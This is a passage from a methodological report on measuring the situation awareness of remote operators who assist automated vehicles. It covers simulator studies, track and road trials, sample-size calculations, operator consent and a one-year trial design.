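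Most participants in these studies were also not operators. Students and young engineers may still be learning the controls when the test begins. The Swedish participants had 15 minutes of introduction and practice. If scores are still rising at the end of a session, the test has partly measured how quickly people learn the interface. The remedy is to train everyone to a set standard and to repeat the test with a smaller group of working operators. Both groups should do better with the same interface, even if their scores differ. If they don't, this may be because working operators are used to their current display and would need a few weeks with the new one.

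Short sessions hide the effects of boredom, though some of the Swedish participants mentioned being bored after only an hour and a half. *Supervising the self-driving car* (2023) assessed the SA of people inside a simulated automated car at two critical moments, one near the start of the drive and one near the end. SA declined among those who only monitored the car, but letting people choose another activity counteracted the decline. Researchers can look for the same decline in remote operators by comparing missed alarms and probe scores from early and late in a session, since an average over the whole session would hide it. Inducing boredom requires long periods in which nothing happens, so each hour of testing yields little data. A simulator session also cannot reproduce boredom that builds up over months.

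Laboratory video usually arrives with little delay and no missing images. Near-perfect scores on questions about distances or small objects may be a sign that the link is unrealistically good. But a simulator can also add delay of its own. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people drove a simulated car with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and two levels of video compression. The researchers measured 413 milliseconds between a steering input and its visible result on the screen before they added any delay, so participants drove with total delays of roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds. Reporting only the added delay would have made the link seem much better than it was.

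The study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues did not measure SA. Participants corrected their steering more often with 300 milliseconds of added delay than with 100. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Video quality had no reliable effect on crashes. The researchers also argue that heart measurements can reveal overload early. This is hard to assess because their results table shows both heart rate and the time between beats increasing, when one should fall as the other rises.

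Operators may not realise how much poor video affects them. *Longtime Effects of Videoquality, Videocanvases and Displays on Situation Awareness* (Georg, Putz and Diermeyer, 2020) reports a five-week study in which video quality significantly affected objective measures of SA but had no significant effect overall on participants' satisfaction. Participants preferred a headset to the other displays, even though results with it were the most sensitive to changes in video quality. A company that compared displays only over a perfect link could therefore choose the one most affected by poor video in service. To avoid this, it can replay delays and image losses recorded from its own vehicles, including the sudden changes as a car moves from one mobile mast to the next. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran everything on one computer, so their link had no such changes.

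Mistakes in a simulator also have no real consequences. In the Coventry experiment, an intervention only notionally assigned the vehicle to somebody else, and 54 per cent of the unnecessary interventions concerned vehicles that were picking up or dropping off passengers. In other tests, the lack of consequences might make people hasty, so that they approve requests within a second or two without looking at the oncoming lane. The researcher can penalise both unsafe approvals and needless delays, for example by reducing a bonus each time. If only unsafe approvals reduce the bonus, participants will learn to make every car wait. A bonus still cannot reproduce the responsibility of the real job. The Swedish participants asked who would be liable if they hit something they had not had enough information to avoid, and whether they could lose their driving licence for a wrong decision.

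The last problem is that a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. Schrank and colleagues chose three requests from a catalogue because these were typical of routine work. This is reasonable for a first test of a workstation, but the requests that lead to accidents may not be typical. A scene is probably too simple if nearly everyone gets every question right, or if nothing moves except what the question is about. Researchers can base scenes on requests from a live service, leave in activity irrelevant to the decision, and ask people outside the design team to write some scenes. Some of the vehicle's messages should also be wrong, because participants who see only correct ones have no reason to check them against the video.

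### A test of two interfaces

Suppose a company wants to know whether operators understand a scene better if they can replay the 20 seconds before the request. It compares its current interface with one that adds this replay. It trains 32 people until they can handle ten practice requests in a row without help. Each person then uses both interfaces, on different days.

The researcher prepares 24 scenes, including the roadworks, and divides them into two sets of 12 that were about equally difficult in a pilot test. Nobody sees the same scene twice. The researcher splits the participants into four groups of eight, so that neither practice nor an easier set favours one interface.

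| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current interface, set A | Replay, set B |
| 2 | Current interface, set B | Replay, set A |
| 3 | Replay, set A | Current interface, set B |
| 4 | Replay, set B | Current interface, set A |

In each set, eight requests require action, such as letting the car go or drawing a path, and the other four require none. For example, if a car asks to pass a stopped van whose driver is just getting back in, the operator should leave the car where it is. Someone who approved every request could be right up to two-thirds of the time, so the researcher reports results for the two kinds separately. Both kinds of stop last equally long and come with similar messages. In two scenes per set, the message is wrong.

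The waits between requests follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four minutes. The chance that a request arrives within the next minute is therefore always 22 per cent, so the operator cannot predict the next request from how long they have already waited. About 8 per cent of the waits last longer than ten minutes. The 12 waits take 48 minutes on average, and with the requests and questions a session lasts a little over an hour. The researcher uses the same sequences of waits with both interfaces.

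Half the requests come over a good link and half over a poor one, and each scene appears equally often with each. The company takes the settings for both links from its own records. The poor link might add 300 milliseconds of delay, compress the video heavily and freeze the image for a second at a random moment. To check the actual delay, the researcher flashes a light in the simulated street and measures how long it takes to appear on the operator's screen.

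In eight of the 12 requests, chosen at random, the simulation stops as soon as the operator replies, before the car moves. The operator then answers five questions and marks each answer as sure or unsure. One of them is the critical question, which the researcher has chosen in advance because it covers the fact on which the decision depends. At the roadworks, this fact is what the car would meet in the open lane. The other four requests continue without a stop, so the researcher can observe whether operators keep watching and correct their mistakes.

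Operators who expect questions may study the scene for longer before replying, so their reply times would not reliably predict those in live service. The researcher still needs the times for the comparison, because a replay that raises scores by ten points but adds 20 seconds to every request may not be worth having.

The test produces 32 × 8 = 256 answers to critical questions for each interface. The precision of the comparison depends on how consistent people are. Suppose the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, as in the earlier example. If people's performance with one interface is unrelated to their performance with the other, the 256 answers are equivalent to about 107 independent ones (256 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2)). If people who do well with one interface do equally well with the other, the differences between people cancel out, and the answers are equivalent to about 320 (256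 ÷ (1 − 0.2)). The test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to about 77 per cent in the first case, and from 60 to about 71 per cent in the second. If a smaller improvement would matter to the company, the test needs more people or more scenes.

### Whether the scores carry over to real operation

No published study appears to have compared operators' SA scores in a simulator with their scores in real remote operation. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on delay, judged its participants' performance "good enough" but concluded that naturalistic studies of real-world remote operation are still needed.

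How much this gap matters depends on what the company wants to decide. If it is choosing between two displays, the one that scores better in the simulator only has to score better in service too, even if both score lower in service. A pass mark or a maximum number of vehicles per operator is harder to justify from simulator results, because the figures themselves have to hold in service.

A company with a live service could begin to test whether its simulator is a good substitute for live operation by rebuilding a few dozen past requests in it, with the delay and image loss recorded at the time. Operators who had not seen these requests would then handle them in the simulator. If the simulator is a good substitute, they should take about as long as the operators who handled the requests live, and make mistakes on the same ones. A match would not prove that SA scores carry over to live operation,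 because the live operators answered no probe questions. But if requests that caused trouble on the road were easy in the simulator, the company would know that the simulator left out something important.

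## Testing on tracks, public roads and in long field trials

A test with a real car on a closed track includes conditions that simulators tend to leave out, such as low sun in the camera and real faults in the video link. The researcher can still blank the operator's screens, provided someone in the car can take over. Blanking the screens is too dangerous on a public road while the operator is controlling the car. In a live service, researchers also have to avoid delaying real requests, and the events they most want to study seldom happen.

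### Closed tracks

In *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, Linkov and Vanžura recommend SAGAT for tests on a track, with a safety driver who takes control when the screens go blank. They do not give a procedure. If the screens go blank first, nobody is driving for a moment, so the researcher should signal the safety driver without the operator noticing and blank the screens only after the driver confirms having control. If this takes two seconds, a car at 20 km/h travels 11 metres, so the ground truth must come from the moment the screens go blank, not the moment the researcher decided to stop.

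After the questions, a simulator can resume the task exactly where it stopped. On a track, the car and the people playing the worker and the oncoming drivers have moved by then, so ending the run is usually simpler. Remote assistance is easier to test because the car has already stopped when the operator is asked for help. The researcher can blank the screens as soon as the operator replies and hold back the reply so that the car stays where it is.

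The safety driver may affect the results. Operators who know that someone on board will brake for them may take more risks. Linkov and Vanžura also point out that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers may behave differently when they see a car without a driver. With someone in the driver's seat, the operator never has to deal with that behaviour.

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people, mostly students, remotely drive a car-sized vehicle around a 40-metre course of cones in a car park. Each person drove one lap with each of three views: ordinary cameras, an elevated view built from lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), and the front camera combined with a lidar view from above. The session took about 45 minutes. Participants rated usability and workload after each lap, and the researchers recorded lap times, collisions, and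 how accurately people steered, parked and stopped. They did not use the recommended freeze probes.

Participants rated the combined camera and lidar view the most usable, at 78 out of 100, compared with 65 for the cameras alone and 51 for lidar alone. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined view enhances situation awareness, but they did not measure it. Collisions did not differ significantly between the views, averaging 1.5 per lap with the cameras and 1.6 with the combined view.

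The task that came closest to measuring SA was stopping at a line, which required participants to know where the front of the vehicle was. On average they stopped 45 centimetres from the line with the cameras and 27 centimetres from it with the combined view, but this difference was not statistically significant. Lap time was the only driving measure that differed significantly. Asking participants how far they were from the line just before they stopped would have tested their knowledge more directly.

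The researchers also removed about 7 per cent of the measurements as outliers, so that extreme manoeuvres would not distort the averages. In a study of SA, those manoeuvres are worth examining, because they may have occurred when someone lost track of where the vehicle was.

With 18 participants, this was still a large study by the standards of the field. Kuczma and colleagues list eight earlier papers that used full-size vehicles. They give no participant count for five of them, and the other three had eight participants each.

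### Trials at working sites

Researchers have also studied remote operation in settings where companies use it, or plan to use it, for real work. Mutzenich tested remotely driven pallet jacks, a basic type of forklift, with a company's staff in South San Francisco. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, interviewed people who had remotely driven a 40-tonne automated truck intended to supply Nissan's factory in north-east England over a 5G link. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Design Recommendations for Operation Center HMIs in Automated Fleet Operations*, evaluated a control centre for automated vehicles in the German project Campus FreeCity.

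| Trial | Participants | Data collected | Treatment of SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet jacks (Mutzenich) | 5 working operators, over two days | Time per pallet, workload, sense of presence, sickness | Observed and discussed, but not scored |
| 5G truck (Li and colleagues) | 6 remote drivers, after using the system | Interviews about attitudes, difficulties and needs | Left to future work |
| Campus FreeCity (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth) | 20 people with little experience of remote operation | Questionnaires and interviews on acceptance, control, safety, workload, usability and immersion | Participants described problems with spatial awareness |

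The pallet jack trial compared a flat screen with a wider, curved one. Operators moved pallets about 7 per cent faster with the flat screen, but they were used to it, and the camera views were arranged differently on the two screens. The statistical analysis accounted for some operators being slower than others, but assumed that the screen affected them all equally. The trial had only five operators, so the result may not apply to others.

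Mutzenich's observations during the trial are more informative about SA than the delivery times. At one point the image from the main camera lagged by three to four seconds. The operator kept treating it as live, although the other cameras showed the machine heading into the warehouse racks. On other occasions the sound failed, and operators often drove faster. One explained, "I can't hear the damage I am doing". Timing alone would record a slow delivery in the first case and a fast one in the second. Both cases suggest questions for a later test, such as which camera image is out of date.

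In the truck trial, the remote drivers said that their decisions to go or wait matched those of the safety driver on board, but one also said they would not authorise a move without the safety driver's authority. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the remote drivers understood the scene. A better test would have both people record their decisions separately before they speak. According to the UK Telecoms Innovation Network (UKTIN, 2023), the truck would ask the safety driver for help first, and the remote driver would take over only if that failed. Tests of the remote driver's SA in that arrangement would have to include requests that arrive late.

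In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues studied remote drivers who had worked on real roads, because much of the earlier research had used novices in simulated or controlled settings.

### Public roads

Linkov and Vanžura rule out SAGAT on public roads. They consider SPAM possible but potentially unsafe, and prefer eye tracking and observer ratings because these do not interfere with driving. They also regard self-ratings as safe but doubt that they measure SA. Researchers in the trials above mostly chose questionnaires and interviews, even on the closed course where freeze probes were possible. The effort required is one likely reason. Green and colleagues found the same pattern in military operational testing, where SA measurement is inconsistent and rarely objective. They note that tailoring questions to a particular job takes considerable effort.

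The ban on freezing need only apply to the operator in control. A company could seat a second operator at another desk, with the same video and request but no connection to the car's controls. The researcher could then blank the second operator's screens at any moment without affecting the car. This operator would not feel responsible for the outcome. They would also need to choose cameras separately, since seeing where a colleague looks would reveal what matters. The method takes up a second person's time, but it allows freeze probes in real traffic.

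Establishing the ground truth is harder on public roads than on a track. At roadworks, the car's sensors record where a worker stood, but not which vehicle the worker meant to wave on. Green and colleagues recommend having accurate data on what happened soon after the event. For a request at roadworks, the company should keep the video up to at least a minute after the operator's reply, and two people who do not know what the operator answered should label it separately. Some questions about the future will still have no answer. For example, if the operator told the car to wait, the video may not show what the car would have met in the open lane.

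### Too few critical requests

Suppose a company runs ten vehicles for 12 hours a day and each sends a help request every two hours. The operators receive 10 × 12 ÷ 2 = 60 requests a day. If 1 per cent of these are critical (a wrong answer could cause a crash), a 90-day trial yields 60 × 90 × 0.01 = 54 critical requests. Twelve operators would get an average of 4.5 each, though by chance some could easily get only one or two and others eight or nine.

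At that rate, an operator would need more than three years to meet the 59 critical scenes needed to show an error rate below 5 per cent. Even if the 12 operators together handled all 54 requests correctly, their true error rate could be slightly above 5 per cent.

Comparing two displays takes longer still. Suppose a new display cuts the share of critical requests that operators get wrong from 10 to 5 per cent. With 27 requests for each display, the company would expect about three errors with the old one and one with the new, a difference that often arises by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 435 critical requests per display, which the ten vehicles would take four years to produce.

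This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but one set of badly marked roadworks could produce a dozen similar requests in a week. Before the trial, the company also has to decide what counts as critical, and someone who does not know the outcome should classify the requests. If staff label a request critical only after something has gone wrong, nearly every critical request will contain an error.

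### What else changes over a year

A longer trial yields more critical requests, and researchers also want to study people over longer periods. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a simulation study in which 23 people helped automated cars through roadworks, calls for data on prolonged exposure, and Kuczma and colleagues plan to study how people adapt over time. However, the job itself also changes more in a longer trial.

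A delivery-robot service in Seoul is an extreme example. In *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, Rojas (2026) reports that remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original figure over two years. One operator now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, an operator intervenes about as often as at the start, but for roughly eight times as many robots. Rojas gives no data on the operators' SA, and a score from the first month would be of little use for judging their SA in the job they do now.

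Software updates can also change which requests reach the operators. Suppose operators always answer 95 per cent of easy requests and 75 per cent of hard ones correctly. If nine requests in ten are easy, their overall score is 93 per cent. If an update then lets the cars handle most of the easy requests themselves, so that half of those remaining are hard, the score falls to 85 per cent. The company might conclude that its operators had become careless, when only the mix of requests had changed. Reporting easy and hard requests separately would avoid this mistake.

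Operators change as well. In the pallet jack trial, they got steadily faster whichever screen they used first, and some copied techniques they had watched colleagues use. One operator made time-consuming errors after some months on leave. Linkov and Vanžura cite research in which SA fell as trust in automation grew, and rose after drivers had seen or been involved in a hazardous event. Operators may therefore check less carefully after months without a serious problem, but more carefully after a near miss. Boredom can also lower SA. If weaker operators leave, the average score can rise without anyone improving.

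Winter brings darkness and low sun, bad weather can weaken the signal, and new routes bring unfamiliar junctions. The company should record these changes and the software version in use for each request, and tell operators about updates that affect them. In the simulator study *Operating in the Unknown*, participants who noticed an unannounced change in delay seemed more frustrated.

If every operator gets a new display on the same day, comparing scores before and after cannot separate the display's effect from that of other changes, such as the season or the mix of requests. The company can solve part of the problem by giving the display to half the operators first. It can also test everyone several times a year on recorded reference scenes, using new scenes of similar difficulty each time. The season and the mix of requests don't affect the recordings, so a change in scores is more likely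 to come from the operators or their display.

### Measuring around live requests

Operators who monitor a fleet can answer questions between requests, such as which of their vehicles is stationary. Researchers can check answers about position and status against the vehicle log. The scores mainly describe quiet periods, when operators have time to answer. The questions may also distract operators. Linkov and Vanžura cite a study in which the sound of an incoming text message reduced drivers' SA for the next 10 to 30 seconds. The software should therefore withdraw a question as soon as a request arrives, and the researcher should check whether operators make more errors on requests that closely follow a question. Answers to even short questions add up to a running score for each employee, so operators need to know who can see it.

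Researchers can ask more detailed questions by replaying a logged request. They play the recording up to the moment the operator replied, blank the screen and ask what the operator knew at that point. Blanking the screen can affect the results. In an experiment that Linkov and Vanžura describe, experienced drivers answered better than inexperienced ones when the screen went black, but the difference disappeared when the last image stayed visible.

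Operators may notice things in the replay that they missed the first time, and they may know how the request ended. The researcher should therefore ask the scored questions straight after the request, without a replay, and use the replay to find out why an answer was wrong. The video, including the minute after the reply, provides the ground truth. The company should include some ordinary requests chosen at random, because if it replays only requests that went badly, operators will look worse than they are and the interviews will feel like disciplinary hearings. The recordings may also show passengers and passers-by who did not consent to the study.

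Staged requests can supply the critical events that real traffic rarely provides. The company inserts a recorded or simulated request, to which it already knows the right answer, into the normal queue. The software must keep the reply from reaching a real vehicle and drop the staged request if a real one arrives. Operators may recognise a staged request if, for example, it shows sunshine on a rainy day, so the researcher should ask afterwards whether they suspected anything. A staged hazard may also make operators more alert for a while, and if staged requests are too common, operators may start to treat real ones as tests. Operators should agree beforehand to receive staged requests without knowing when, and the company should reveal each one soon afterwards.

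Operators can briefly rate their own situation awareness at the end of each shift. These ratings can't be checked against a ground truth and largely reflect confidence and workload, but a sudden drop can show which requests to review. Operators will probably give high ratings every time if their managers can see the scores. Green and colleagues accept established self-ratings unless the system being tested is designed to improve situation awareness, in which case they want objective measures.

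Gaze and decision logs cover every request, including the critical ones, and need no extra effort from the operator. They can show that someone replied before looking at the oncoming lane, but not what the person understood. A synchronised recording of the screens serves as the ground truth. Eye trackers work poorly for some people, whose data will be missing more often. Eye tracking is also the most intrusive surveillance described here, since a recording of a whole shift may reveal tiredness, illness or time spent looking away. The company can limit this by recording only from when a request arrives until a minute after the reply.

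### Consent when the employer runs the test

The operators in the pallet jack trial volunteered and had no contractual duty to take part. Colleagues covered their normal work, and a university ethics committee reviewed the procedures. Visiting clients and senior managers sometimes stood behind the participants and watched. Mutzenich thinks this is unlikely to have affected the results, because the operators were used to an audience. Being watched could still make it harder for someone to stop partway through.

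Operators find it even harder to refuse to take part in a trial that lasts a year and takes place during normal shifts. Someone outside the company should collect the consent forms and hold the names, so that managers do not learn who declined or withdrew. The company should promise in writing not to use the results for pay, promotion or discipline. With only 12 operators, even averages can identify people. A result for "the night shift" may describe two employees, so managers should see only results for groups of at least five. In *Campus FreeCity*, Schwindt-Drews (2025) archived the interview transcripts from the German trial with restricted access. This is a sensible model for material that could identify someone.

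Researchers cannot keep operators' results completely secret when lives are at stake. If they find that an operator repeatedly sends cars into oncoming traffic, they cannot wait until the end of the year to report it. The company and its operators should agree in advance which kinds of error trigger action and what that action is. For example, an operator who twice gives a wrong answer to a critical question while sure it is right could stop handling live requests, without losing pay, until they have retrained.

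### A plan for one year

Suppose the company with ten vehicles and 12 operators wants to know whether letting operators replay the 20 seconds before a request helps in live service as well as in the simulator. Before the trial, it completes the task analysis, defines critical requests, obtains consent and rehearses the procedure on a track. It then randomly assigns the operators to two groups of six.

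| Months | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Current interface | Current interface |
| 5–8 | Replay | Current interface |
| 9–12 | Replay | Replay |

Months 5 to 8 are the most informative, because both groups then work in the same weather with the same vehicle software. If group A improves and group B does not, the replay is a likely cause. If both improve equally, practice or an update is a better explanation. The company should avoid major updates in the two weeks before and after each switch, except for urgent safety fixes.

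| Measure | How often | Expected yield in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions straight after a reply, each marked sure or unsure | 1 real request in 20 | 2,190 answers about 1,095 requests |
| Staged critical requests, with one critical question each | 2 per operator per month | 288 answers |
| Replay interviews | Every real critical request, plus as many ordinary ones | About 440 interviews |
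| Recorded reference scenes with freeze probes | 10 per operator at the end of months 1, 4, 8 and 12 | 480 scenes |
| Self-rating | End of every shift | A trend for each operator |
| Eye tracking during requests | 2 weeks per quarter, separate consent | Gaze data for about 3,400 requests if everyone agrees |

The burden on operators would be modest. On average, each operator would answer questions after a real request less than twice a week, and staged requests would make up little more than 1 per cent of all requests.

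The company's main outcome, chosen in advance, is the share of critical questions that operators answer correctly in staged requests. The trial collects 144 of these answers for each interface over the year. If the answers were independent, that would be almost enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent. But each operator gives several answers, and the analysis has to allow for gradual change over the year, so the trial could miss an improvement of that size. At the end of month 8, 60 reference scenes for each interface provide a separate check.

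The company also reports confident errors on critical questions and operators' reply times, with separate results for new staff. Anyone returning from more than four weeks' leave completes a few extra reference scenes before handling live requests.

An independent safety officer can suspend any part of the trial. Staged requests stop at once if one of them delays a real request or if a reply to a staged request reaches a real vehicle. The questions that follow replies stop if answering them causes an operator to overlook a car that is still moving. At the end of the year, the company publishes the scores along with the number of operators who withdrew and the number of questions that went unanswered, because awareness may have been poorest among the people and at the moments missing from the data.
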